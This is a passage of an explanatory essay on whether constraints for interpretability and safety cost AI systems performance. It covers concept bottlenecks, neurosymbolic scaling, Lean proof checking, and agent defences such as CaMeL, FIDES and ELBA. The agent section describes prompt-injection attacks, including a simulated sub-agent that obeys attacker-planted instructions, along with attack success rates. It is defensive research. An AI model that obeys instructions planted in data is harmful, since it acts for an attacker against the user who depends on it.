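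All four concept designs predicted the concepts accurately, so the side channels didn't make the named values less reliable. The researchers also switched groups of related concepts on and off and measured the probability of the associated words. Switching a group on more than doubled that probability in the concepts-only model and the isolated design, but increased it less in the design with the unrestricted side channel. The contrast between on and off was sharpest in the Steerling-style model, where suppressing a group reduced the probability to nearly zero.

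These results favour the isolated design over a carelessly built side channel, since it predicted text better and kept more of the concepts' influence. They give less support to the claim that constraints barely reduce performance. The strict bottleneck performed much worse even on simple stories. With its side channel off, the isolated design did about as badly as the concepts-only model, so most of its fluency came from the unnamed content of the side channel. Barbiero and colleagues write in their abstract that their models match opaque ones, but in their results section they claim only that the side channels close most of the gap.

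The comparison also wasn't quite even, because the isolated design had 43% more parameters than the opaque model and the unrestricted design had more than twice as many as the opaque model, though these counts include some values that training doesn't adjust. An opaque model with six million parameters might have widened the gap.

The perplexity results shouldn't be generalized far beyond this setting. The experiment covers one size of core, one narrow kind of text and a tiny vocabulary, so it can't show whether the gap grows or shrinks with scale. Steerling-8B has over a thousand times as many parameters as any of the concept models except the unrestricted one. The method of isolation does carry over, because blocking the side channel's influence on the readable part works the same way at any size.

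### Can the symbolic part scale?

Critics of neurosymbolic systems also complain that logic is too slow for large problems. Marra and colleagues list this among the field's misconceptions, though they concede that the underlying difficulty is real. A system that combines uncertain perceptions with rules may have to add up the probabilities of every combination of symbols that the rules allow, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially. Engineers can compile the rules into an arithmetic circuit and use it to answer many questions in time proportional to its size, but the circuit itself may become exponentially large.

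Marra and colleagues reply that exact calculation is often unnecessary. Some algorithms keep an upper and a lower bound on the answer and narrow the gap until time runs out. Others sample combinations, train a network to approximate the calculation, or replace one global calculation with many local ones. They say the local approach has allowed training on protein-design problems with several thousand interacting amino acids. Approximation can reduce accuracy or weaken guarantees, so they want researchers to test how each method scales instead of dismissing the whole field.

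This is a good answer to the complaint about speed. An algorithm that tightens its bounds with more computing time also resembles the search methods Sutton recommends. But the bitter lesson objection is mainly about the information that the symbols leave out, which a faster solver can't recover. Marra and colleagues warn that wrong or overly restrictive constraints may reduce performance. They also hypothesize that built-in rules could let smaller models learn from less data. The supporting results they cite come from structured tasks, such as adding numbers longer than those in the training data.

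*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) proposes constraining the model only at several checkpoints inside the computation, to limit what is left out. At each checkpoint, the system must express its intermediate state in symbols that people understand and that later steps depend on. In Yang's example, a system handling a refund request has a checkpoint for the refund amount, so the company can inspect and correct the number before the system acts on it.

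Yang argues that weaker designs don't allow this kind of correction. A language model's written reasoning may not reflect its actual computation, and a single bottleneck shows only one stage of a multi-step process. But making every part of the network readable would constrain it too much. A network with $d$ dimensions can store a number of concepts that grows exponentially with $d$ by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, but that number would grow only in proportion to $d$ if every direction had to have one clean meaning.

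Yang takes the objection seriously but reports no experiments and lists three unsolved problems. No symbolic vocabulary covers as many subjects as a language model does, and Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write down general knowledge by hand, shows how hard it is to build one. Existing systems mostly follow a fixed workflow for one task. It is also unclear which kinds of knowledge belong in symbols and which in the network. The refund example is weak support for checkpoints inside the model, because ordinary code could check the amount when the system tries to make the payment. An internal checkpoint would add more if it showed how the system arrived at the amount, such as which purchase and refund rule it used.

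### Judging a constraint by its purpose

Some constraints exist to let people check a system's work, and their defenders can justify them on that ground even if they reduce accuracy. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, where a few more mistakes hardly matter. In high-stakes decisions, even one mistake may be unacceptable. On this view, the errors people catch through such checking should count in the constraint's favor.

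Rudin describes a neural network for reading x-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the images. The word indicated the type of equipment and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs, so the network's accuracy could drop when a hospital changed its equipment. A rule that used the word openly would have been easy to spot. A bottleneck of clinical concepts would have excluded it, unless the information leaked in through a concept's value.

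A simple calculation shows how much checking has to achieve. If people catch and correct a share $q$ of the constrained model's errors, and none of the end-to-end model's, the constrained system lets through fewer errors when

$$(E+B)(1-q) < E, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{B}{E+B}.$$

With the fixed penalty of 3 percentage points from the earlier table, people need to catch 13% of the constrained model's errors when the end-to-end model errs on 20% of cases, 60% when it errs on 2%, and 75% when it errs on 1%. So the argument from purpose doesn't fully answer the bitter lesson objection. If the penalty stays fixed while end-to-end models improve, people have to catch a growing share of the constrained model's errors to justify it. The required share is higher still if people can also catch some of the end-to-end model's errors by other means.

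The calculation treats all errors as equal and independent, which sometimes understates the value of constraints. A reviewer who finds a fault like the "portable" rule can fix it once and prevent thousands of wrong results. Catching the one error in a hundred that would kill a patient may be worth more than catching the rest. But checking takes time, and people sometimes change correct values to wrong ones.

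The objector can also answer that whoever buys the system may not pay for any of this. Rudin's best-known case supports that answer. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, takes in more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that on data from Broward County, Florida, it was no more accurate than three rules. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the comparison is weak evidence about end-to-end learning, but it does show that a free, readable model of equal accuracy didn't displace an expensive secret one.

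Rudin attributes this partly to profit, since nobody can charge for each use of three rules that anyone can copy. The company that sold the tool also loses nothing if a typing error causes a prisoner to serve a longer sentence. If a clerk has a 1% chance of mistyping each of 130 factors, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. Even if that is true for society as a whole, the buyer may have no reason to pay for the analyst.

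She thinks only policy can overcome the profit motive, and suggests a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Such a rule would have helped with COMPAS. It wouldn't apply when a constraint makes a system somewhat less accurate but much easier to check, which is when the buyer's reluctance matters most.

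## The case for constraining only inputs, actions and outputs

Rudin and Barbiero both want the decision-making part of a system to work in a form people can follow. Other designers drop that demand and constrain only the network's inputs, actions and outputs. This should weaken the bitter lesson objection, because a designer can replace the network with a better one and keep the same restrictions.

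Constraining only inputs, actions and outputs doesn't fully answer the objection. These constraints can still rule out correct solutions, and any resulting loss in performance may remain however good the model becomes. So far, they have reduced the performance of AI agents much more than that of systems that prove theorems.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design that prevents untrusted text from determining what an agent does. It builds on the pairing of a privileged model that plans and a quarantined model that reads, adding an explicit program and a set of labels. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the draft contract to the client mentioned in this morning's meeting notes. CaMeL would handle this roughly as follows.

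1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a complete program for it: fetch the notes, find the client's email address in them, fetch the contract, send the contract to that address. It does this before the system has read any of the documents.
2. An interpreter, which does the job of the orchestrator in the earlier design, runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them in a variable.
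3. When the program needs the address, the interpreter passes the notes to the quarantined model. This model must return a value in the format the program specifies, here an email address.
4. Every value carries a label, which CaMeL calls a capability. According to *SPA* (2026), which describes a later agent design, it records where the data originated and who may receive it. The address has a label that points back to the notes, while the contract's label might list the user and two colleagues as its permitted readers.
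5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter runs the policy for the email tool, a short function that someone has written for that tool alone. If the policy lets only permitted readers receive a document, and the client isn't one of them, the email doesn't go out.

The notes can therefore affect which address the program uses, but they can't add a step to it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this control flow integrity, meaning that the planner alone fixes which functions run, in what order and under what conditions. The guarantee holds however badly the quarantined model behaves, and it requires no change to either network.

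Researchers usually measure the loss in task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in four simulated environments (an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack). Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks. In tests by Costa and colleagues, an ordinary agent with no checks completed about 82%, averaged over all the tasks. Because these were separate experiments, the difference of 15 points is only a rough guide. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from defences of this type at up to 30%.

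### FIDES and the tasks that depend on data

A plan written in advance works badly when the right next step depends on what a document contains. Microsoft's FIDES system plans one action at a time instead. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than anything the planner has read, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable on unread or ask a quarantined model about it. It can also open the variable, but everything it does afterwards counts as influenced by untrusted data, which rules out most consequential actions.

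Costa and colleagues also describe a way to show the planner only a little of the untrusted data. The planner can request an answer as a yes or no, one item from a short list, or free text, and the label records how much information that form can carry. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any of the last three emails asks for a meeting. The planner needs only a yes or no, or one bit, and a policy may allow it to act on one bit from an untrusted email when it wouldn't allow free text. The quarantined model then extracts the details, and FIDES passes them to the calendar without showing them to the planner. Costa and colleagues didn't test the strict version of this feature because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it.

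The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o completed when not under attack. The last column gives the percentage of tasks in which the right sequence of actions depends on what the data contains.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks | Tasks that depend on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
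| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 43.8 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 42.9 |

With the checks on, none of the benchmark's attacks achieved anything the policies forbade. In banking and Slack, however, the checks also blocked many legitimate actions. They did not reduce the ordinary agent's performance in travel, since the travel policies allow most tools to run on untrusted data as long as nothing confidential leaks. FIDES did worse there because GPT-4o had trouble handling variables it couldn't read.

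That problem shrank when Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1, an early reasoning model, and FIDES's score on the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. Supporters of boundary constraints would hope for this result, since the stronger model improved the score without anyone having to redesign the constraint.

But a stronger network doesn't help when the policy forbids an action. Nine of the 21 Slack tasks depend on data, so under these policies even a perfect planner could count on completing only the other twelve. It might complete a few more if the data happened to require nothing forbidden. The ordinary agent without checks completed between 19 and 20. This shortfall is the fixed penalty $B$ from the earlier arithmetic, but here it comes from a rule about actions instead of a list of concepts.

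### The successors of 2026

Newer systems are designed to forbid less. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents ELBA, in which the agent writes its actions as small programs in Haskell, a programming language where a program's type specifies what effects it can have, such as reading a file or sending a message. ELBA checks each program's type before running it and sends faulty programs back to the model for another try.

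An agent in ELBA can also read data and then write its next program in response. It does this by calling a sub-agent, which works under the same limits or stricter ones. If the sub-agent reads an untrusted web page, its privileges drop to the page's level, but it keeps whatever tools that level allows, whereas CaMeL's quarantined model never has tools.

Zhou and colleagues compared the two systems on the Slack tasks using recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Without policies, CaMeL keeps its two separate models but doesn't check where data goes. The table shows how many of the 21 tasks each system completed.

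| Model | CaMeL, no policies | CaMeL, with policies | ELBA, no policies | ELBA, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT 5.4 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

CaMeL loses 9 to 12 tasks to its policies, which account for most of its loss, and far fewer to separating the planner from the data. ELBA loses 6 to 8 tasks to its policies. The margins of error are wide with only 21 tasks, but ELBA kept its lead of nearly two to one in larger sets of runs with attacks. The two systems also enforce different policies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture. ELBA took about three times as long to run as CaMeL.

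FIDES completed about ten of these 21 tasks with GPT-4o in 2025, and ELBA did no better with models from 2026. This comparison is only suggestive because their policies also differ, but it fits the idea that better models regain the performance lost to working with hidden data and not the performance lost to forbidden actions.

All four models in the table resisted every standard attack in the Slack suite even with the policies off, so an objector could argue that capable models no longer need them. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case, in which a sub-agent obeys whatever instructions an attacker has planted. Up to 42% of attacks then succeeded without the policies. With the policies on, none succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 67–76% to 40–48%. Whether the protection justifies completing fewer tasks depends on how likely the worst case is and how much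 damage it would do, and a benchmark can't measure either.

ELBA's data-provenance test shows a constraint that fits its task better. Zhou and colleagues asked agents to compile bibliographies on 100 computer science topics, and wrote a policy requiring every entry to come unaltered from DBLP, a bibliographic database. An ordinary agent with web search got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations. ELBA made no such errors in 925. The policy only prevented the agent from making up entries, so it could still search, sort and choose freely.

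#### Counting the human approvals

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons like these misstate how much protection reduces an agent's performance. Commercial agents commonly ask for a person's approval before consequential actions, whether or not anything is wrong. Running the unprotected agent without interruption in a benchmark amounts to giving it unlimited approvals, while the protected agent gets none. They propose counting the approvals each agent would need for the tasks it completes, and measuring the share of tasks it can complete with at most $k$ approvals.

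By that measure the labels save work, because the system has to ask for approval only when it can't establish that an action complies with the policy. Basic label tracking cut the number of approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the completion rate. Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, a successor to FIDES that gives the planner the policies so that it can take them into account. It completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES with no approvals, and cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

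Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document, so that someone who receives an email with a ten-item to-do list can read and endorse it once instead of confirming ten separate actions. This recovers some of the tasks that depend on data, but it moves a decision from the software to a person. Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of frequent confirmation requests, so fewer requests may also mean better answers.

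#### Screens, memory and policies

These systems all depend on actions having fixed meanings. An email tool has a recipient and a message, so a policy can refer to both. An agent that operates a computer through the screen issues commands such as "click at these coordinates", and the same click might log in or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues conclude that CaMeL-style policies don't transfer to such agents, and they keep only the separation of planning from reading.

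The planner has to write the whole plan before seeing the screen, including what to do if a cookie banner appears or a click fails. The plans average 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never runs. On OSWorld, a benchmark of real computer tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. It improved some small open models by up to 19%, perhaps because a careful plan helps a weak model more than the loss of feedback hurts it.

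Labels also spread, a problem security researchers call label creep. Once an agent with a memory has read something sensitive, everything it later produces carries the sensitive label, and the policy blocks more and more of it. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep in groups of agents that share a task and found that it depended a good deal on how the agents were connected. With five agents and four sensitive tool calls out of 20, sending all messages through a central coordinator raised the share of calls that carried the sensitive label by about five percentage points over an ideal layout. Direct links between all the agents avoided this increase, and using more agents slowed the spread, but the number of direct links to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents.

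No layout stopped label creep completely, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that these systems need ways to remove labels safely. Their simulation contains no language model and counts labelled calls, not failed tasks, so it is better evidence of how labels spread than of what users lose. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tests an agent with a formally verified interpreter on AgentDojo's banking tasks and similarly finds that some types of task can't go ahead unless someone relaxes the defence. In a formal design, that exception has to appear explicitly in the program, where a reviewer can find it.

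Someone also has to write the policies. *SPA* points out that CaMeL's guarantees depend on each tool's policy being correct and complete, since no single rule covers all data flows. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security start-up, expect duplicated and inconsistent rules in organisations with hundreds of tools. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, add that permission at one boundary doesn't carry over to the next. For example, an assistant may be allowed to read a record but not to send it to an outside service to be summarised.

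### Proof checkers, before and after the answer

Boundary constraints work better in mathematics because it has an exact standard for a correct output. The systems below check proofs with Lean, which is also the programming language in which people or models write them.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof worked entirely inside Lean. According to Nature Asia (2025), the system automatically translated 80 million mathematical statements into Lean and then learned to prove them by reinforcement learning. This was possible because Lean's checker could determine which attempts had succeeded, much as the rules of chess determined which games AlphaZero had won. The hand-built checker supplied the training signal that let learning scale, so it's hard to count it as a restraint on learning.

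In July 2024 AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a companion system for geometry, solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People had first translated the problems into formal language by hand. Google DeepMind (2024) described the result as the first AI performance at silver-medal level. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) published the method in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* and acknowledged that it had limitations on other kinds of difficult problem.

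A year later, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, and human graders marked the results. This shows that a system can reach this level without writing its proofs in Lean. It also looks like another case for Sutton's list of general systems overtaking specialised ones, though the comparison is loose because the problems were different and the 2025 models were newer.

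Olympiad proofs are easier for humans to grade than research proofs because they are short and the problems have known solutions. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions with their AI models. OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Once a model can produce such arguments faster than experts can read them, checking proofs limits progress more than finding them does.

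Lean was later used again, but at a different point in the process. At the start of August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its model Astra had solved ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. Quartz (2026) reports that the solutions came with a 249-page manuscript and a Lean proof of every result, with no step left unproved. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that the model first found the arguments, people then used it to write them up, and it translated each one into Lean only after that. Finding the solutions used tokens worth about $2,000 at the prices of an existing OpenAI model.

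OpenAI's larger release of 6 October 2026, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, contains 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many, but not all, have Lean proofs, and OpenAI says the results without them could contain errors. The checker now comes at the end of the process for the formalised results. The other results have no such check, so readers have to rely on experts or on the model's record.

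The bitter lesson objection seems right about using Lean to search for proofs, but not about using it to check them. Making a model search in a formal language restricts how it can work, and general models no longer need that restriction to solve hard problems. Checking a finished proof doesn't restrict how the model finds it, and becomes more useful as models produce more proofs. The published accounts describe how the results came about but not how OpenAI trained the model, so formal checking may also have been part of the training.

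Even Lean can delay a correct proof in a poorly covered field, because it can't certify an argument until someone has formalised the mathematics it relies on. But that delay shrinks as models get better at formalising, whereas the agent policies above keep forbidding the same actions.

### What a boundary can't check

Lean verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement matches what the mathematician meant. For instance, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers never goes below zero, so $3 - 5$ equals 0. A translator who forgets this can turn a hard theorem about differences into a trivial one, and Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. Bad translations did little harm in AlphaProof's training, because they still gave the system something to prove, but the same mistake in a final result would make an unproved theorem appear verified.

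Reading one statement is far easier than reading 249 pages of argument, so the checker still saves most of the work. But outside mathematics and some kinds of software, there is often no formal statement to read. A gate on the knee x-ray model could reject any grade outside 0 to 3, but it couldn't check whether a grade of 2 was right, because nobody can define a grade 2 knee in terms of pixels. Similarly, the labels used by the agent that summarises emails establish who may receive the summary, but not whether it is accurate.

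The guarantees also cover less than the word "secure" suggests. Costa and colleagues prove that their label checks can enforce explicit secrecy, meaning that confidential data doesn't flow directly to someone who isn't allowed to read it. An observer might still infer something about the data from which actions the agent takes. Preventing that would more or less require barring the agent from any publicly visible action once it has read anything confidential, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive to be practical.

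CaMeL also partly explains why a system acted, because its plan is a program that a person can read before it runs. In the contract example, the plan would show the agent taking an address from the notes and sending one document to it. A reader could then predict the agent's actions fairly well, but wouldn't learn why the model chose that plan over another. FIDES explains less because it chooses each action as it goes, so a reviewer has only a record of the actions and of the sources that could have influenced them.

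Costa and colleagues found a case where that record would mislead. A banking task asked the agent to change the user's password if there was a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transactions' descriptions, which were untrusted, and showed the planner only trusted fields such as amounts and dates. The planner judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without looking at the description. The benchmark counted the task as a success, and the policy had worked as designed, since only trusted data had influenced the decision. If the user asked why her password had changed, the labels would show which fields the planner had read, but not that it had treated the size of a payment as a sign of fraud.

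## How much accuracy a bottleneck costs

A concept bottleneck restricts the network itself, unlike a policy check or a proof checker. The measured effect on accuracy ranges from a slight gain to a loss of 24 percentage points. To interpret these measurements, it helps to know which part of a loss a better network could recover.

### Why a gap can exist at any scale

Barbiero and colleagues accept that concepts can't reveal more about the right answer than the input does. The reason is the data-processing inequality, which states that processing an observation can't increase the information it carries about something else. The concept values C come from the input X, so anything they reveal about the label Y was already in X. With $I$ again for information, here measured in bits,

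$$I(Y;X) \ge I(Y;C).$$

*On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) gives a short proof, which splits the information that X and C together give about Y in two ways:

$$I(Y;X) + I(Y;C\mid X) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;X\mid C).$$

The vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". The term $I(Y;C\mid X)$ is zero, because someone who has the photograph learns nothing more about the label from values computed from it. That leaves

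$$I(Y;X) - I(Y;C) = I(Y;X\mid C).$$

The loss is therefore the information about the label that the photograph contains and the concept values do not. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the concepts keep all of the photograph's information about the label.

*Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) proves the matching result for accuracy when there are two classes. The best possible classifier using processed input errs at least as often as the best possible one using the original input, because a classifier with the original could always do the processing itself.

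Suppose every image shows a red circle, a blue circle, a red square or a blue square, and these four classes are equally common. The designers have named only one concept, "is a circle". The image gives two bits of information about the class, but the concept gives only one. Even if the task predictor knows the shape, it has to guess the colour, so it is right half the time. A model with this bottleneck therefore can't exceed 50% accuracy, while an end-to-end model can reach 100%. More data and a larger network could make the concept predictor perfect at recognising circles, but they couldn't raise the limit unless the concept's value also carried the colour, which its name doesn't mention.

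An omission doesn't always reduce accuracy this much. If nine in ten circles were red and nine in ten squares were blue, the task predictor could infer the colour from the shape and be right 90% of the time. Real concepts are often correlated like this. For example, the colour of a bird's breast is probably a good predictor of the colour of the rest of its underside. So a model can lose little accuracy when its list omits an important concept, as long as the listed concepts usually vary with the missing one.

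### Where the lost accuracy goes

Debot and Marra argue that some gap is inevitable for a strict bottleneck because people can rarely list everything a task depends on. The concept predictor can also cause errors by getting a value wrong, such as by classifying a black wing as brown. Even when the values are correct, the task predictor may be too simple to combine them into the right answer. A weighted sum, for example, can't express "one or the other but not both".

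These causes need different fixes. Larger networks and more data can reduce wrong concept predictions, at least until the annotations limit accuracy. They can't make a weighted sum express a rule that isn't a weighted sum. A more complex task predictor can express such a rule, but people may not be able to read it. If a concept is missing, the only fix within a strict bottleneck is a better list of concepts.

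One way to tell the causes apart is to give the task predictor the true concept values. If accuracy rises sharply, the concept predictor was making mistakes, and if it stays low, the problem is in the list or the task predictor. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) report the figures needed for this test in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*. They used the bird photographs and a set of 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal, and tested each dataset with a full list of concepts and a much shorter one. The bottleneck in the table passes on only yes-or-no values, which leaves little room to hide extra information in them. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

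| Task | Concepts | Bottleneck | End-to-end model | Weighted sum of true concept values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, full list | 112 | 69.6 | 68.6 | 100 |
| Birds, short list | 22 | 47.9 | 64.8 | 84.9 |
| Animals, full list | 85 | 92.3 | 92.9 | 100 |
| Animals, short list | 9 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 76.2 |

The bottleneck reduces accuracy by almost nothing with the full concept lists, but by 24 points with nine animal concepts. About 16 of those points are lost even when every concept value is correct, so a better image network can't recover them. A more complex rule might get slightly more accuracy from the same nine values.

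The short bird list also causes a large loss of accuracy, but for a different reason. The 22 true values are enough to identify the species 85% of the time, far more often than the end-to-end model does. The bottleneck scores only 48% because it predicts some of the values wrongly. With 112 concepts, a bird with several wrong values may still resemble its own species more than any other, but with only 22, a single mistake is more likely to make it match a different species.

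A better network could recover only some of this loss, because the "true" bird values describe species rather than individual photographs. Koh and colleagues set them by majority vote, so if most photographs of crows show black wings, every crow counts as having black wings, even when its wings are out of view. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared these values with the original annotations of each photograph in CUB, the bird dataset, and found that the two agreed in only about 82% of cases. Their best classifier trained on the annotations of individual photographs reached 37.5% accuracy, compared with the 100% that the species-wide values allow.

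This 37.5% isn't a strict ceiling, since only one online worker annotated each photograph and some of the annotations are wrong. But bottlenecks regularly score above 70% on this dataset, so they are probably using more information about the species than the annotators recorded. Saralajew and colleagues advise against reading much into small differences in accuracy on this dataset.

### Birds and knees in 2020

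In the best-known early result, Koh and colleagues' jointly trained bottleneck model identified the species correctly in 80.1% of bird photographs, compared with 82.5% for their end-to-end model. Accuracy was about 76% in the sequential and independent schemes, where the label can't influence the concept values. The bottleneck models were therefore 2.4 points less accurate than the end-to-end model when training could adjust the concepts to suit the task, and 6.5 to 6.8 points less accurate when it couldn't.

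The end-to-end model already contained a layer with 112 unnamed units, and removing this layer changed its accuracy by only 0.2 points. So the bird model lost accuracy because its units had to match named concepts, not because the bottleneck was narrow.

On the knee x-rays, the bottleneck model did better than the end-to-end model, with a typical error of 0.418 on the scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.441. But this comparison favored the bottleneck, which trained on concept annotations that the end-to-end model never received. Koh and colleagues also trained an end-to-end model to predict the concepts as a side task, without forcing it to use them for the label. This model is a fairer comparison because it learned from the same annotations. It reached 83.8% accuracy on birds, which widens the gap there from 2.4 points to 3.7. On knees its error was 0.425, so the bottleneck's advantage shrank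 to about the size of the random variation between training runs.

Even matching the accuracy of an ordinary end-to-end model is a good result for the bottleneck, and the task helps explain it. Radiologists use the same ten features to grade a knee, so those features contain nearly everything the label depends on. Such features can also make learning easier. The knee bottleneck needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the end-to-end model.

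Koh and colleagues analysed a simplified case to show how this can happen. The relationships are linear, and the label depends on the input only through $k$ concepts, while the input has $d$ dimensions. They compared how far each model's error exceeds the lowest possible error when the training set is large. The ratio of the bottleneck's excess error to the end-to-end model's is at most

$$\frac{k/d + r}{1 + r},$$

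where $r$ is the amount of noise in the concepts divided by the amount in the label. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions and a tenth as much noise in the concepts as in the label, the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the other model's excess error. But both excess errors shrink towards zero as data grows, so the advantage eventually disappears.

Turgeman and Tirer found the same pattern in a two-class problem. They proved that for any finite training set, some way of simplifying the input improves a classifier that would become optimal with unlimited data. In one case that fits their approximate formula, a classifier that receives 1,000 numbers per example errs 34% of the time after training on 100 examples of each class. Reducing the 1,000 numbers to 100 cuts this to 21%. With 10,000 examples of each class, the reduction only cuts the error rate from 16.5% to 15.9%. The larger gain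 with fewer examples agrees with Welling's point about scarce data. The reduction never raises the error rate here, but only because it keeps everything that separates the classes.

The data-processing inequality also compares the best possible classifiers for one fixed kind of data. A bottleneck can do better if conditions change after training. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background, for example all robins against the sky, and then swapped the backgrounds for the test. The end-to-end model had relied on the backgrounds and misclassified 62.7% of the birds, while the jointly trained bottleneck misclassified 48.2%. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and don't expect an arbitrary list of concepts to give the same protection.

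### Concept lists written by a language model

Annotating concepts by hand is expensive, which kept early bottleneck models from being used on large datasets. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the annotators with other models. They prompted the language model GPT-3 to list each class's most important features, the things usually seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Automatic filters removed long phrases, near-duplicates and anything too close to a class name. CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, then supplied the target values for training the concept layer.

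The table shows their results alongside those of Koh and colleagues. Except for the knee x-rays, the scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Year | Dataset | Concepts | Bottleneck | End-to-end model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Bird species | 112 | 80.1 | 82.5 |
| 2020 | Knee x-rays (typical error, lower is better) | 10 | 0.418 | 0.441 |
| 2023 | CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 classes) | 128 | 86.4 | 88.8 |
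| 2023 | CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 classes) | 824 | 65.1 | 70.1 |
| 2023 | Bird species | 211 | 74.3 | 76.7 |
| 2023 | Places365 (types of scene) | 2,202 | 43.7 | 48.6 |
| 2023 | ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4,505 | 72.0 | 76.1 |

The label-free models lost between 2.4 and 5 points. Some of this loss came from their task predictor, a final layer with only 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class so that people can read it. When Oikarinen and colleagues put an equally sparse final layer on an ordinary network, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.4%, which accounts for almost half of the label-free model's loss on that dataset. On Places365 and both CIFAR datasets, the sparse ordinary network did worse than the concept model. Oikarinen and colleagues took this as a sign that the bottleneck itself doesn't reduce accuracy.

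Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, offer a less flattering explanation. In the label-free design, an ordinary image network called the backbone turns image $x$ into a list of numbers, $f(x)$. The concept layer takes weighted sums of those numbers, and the task predictor takes weighted sums of the concept values. Two weighted sums in a row are equivalent to one:

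$$W_f\,\big(W_c\, f(x)\big) = (W_f W_c)\, f(x) = W f(x).$$

The model can therefore behave like a single layer placed directly on the backbone, whatever its concepts are called. On ImageNet the backbone produces 2,048 numbers per image, so 4,505 different weighted sums can preserve all the information in those numbers.

Tapli and colleagues replaced the concept list in models of this type with random strings of letters, and then with words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law. With either list, the models still classified over 85% of images correctly on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. A small accuracy gap in such a model is therefore weak evidence that its named concepts are sufficient for the task.

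### Learning from an opaque teacher

To make the concepts matter, Tapli and colleagues put a nonlinear step (one that sets negative values to zero) inside the concept predictor, so that the two layers no longer collapse into one. With this change, using a nonsense list of concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points. Accuracy also fell with the sensible list. On ImageNet100, a linear probe (a layer placed directly on the backbone) scored 91.3%. The linear version of the concept predictor scored 88.0%, about 3 points lower, and the nonlinear version scored 82.3%, 9 points lower than the probe.

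They then narrowed the gap by distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. The teacher is the linear probe, whose reasoning is opaque because it doesn't use concepts. Training has three stages.

1. The concept predictor learns to match the scores that a vision-language model (a model like CLIP) gives each concept for each image.
2. The teacher learns to classify the images directly from the backbone's output.
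3. The task predictor learns to turn the predicted concept values into a label, using both the correct labels and the teacher's scores.

In the last stage, the loss has the form

$$\alpha\,(L_{\text{label}} + L_{\text{sparse}}) + \beta\,T^2 L_{\text{teacher}}.$$

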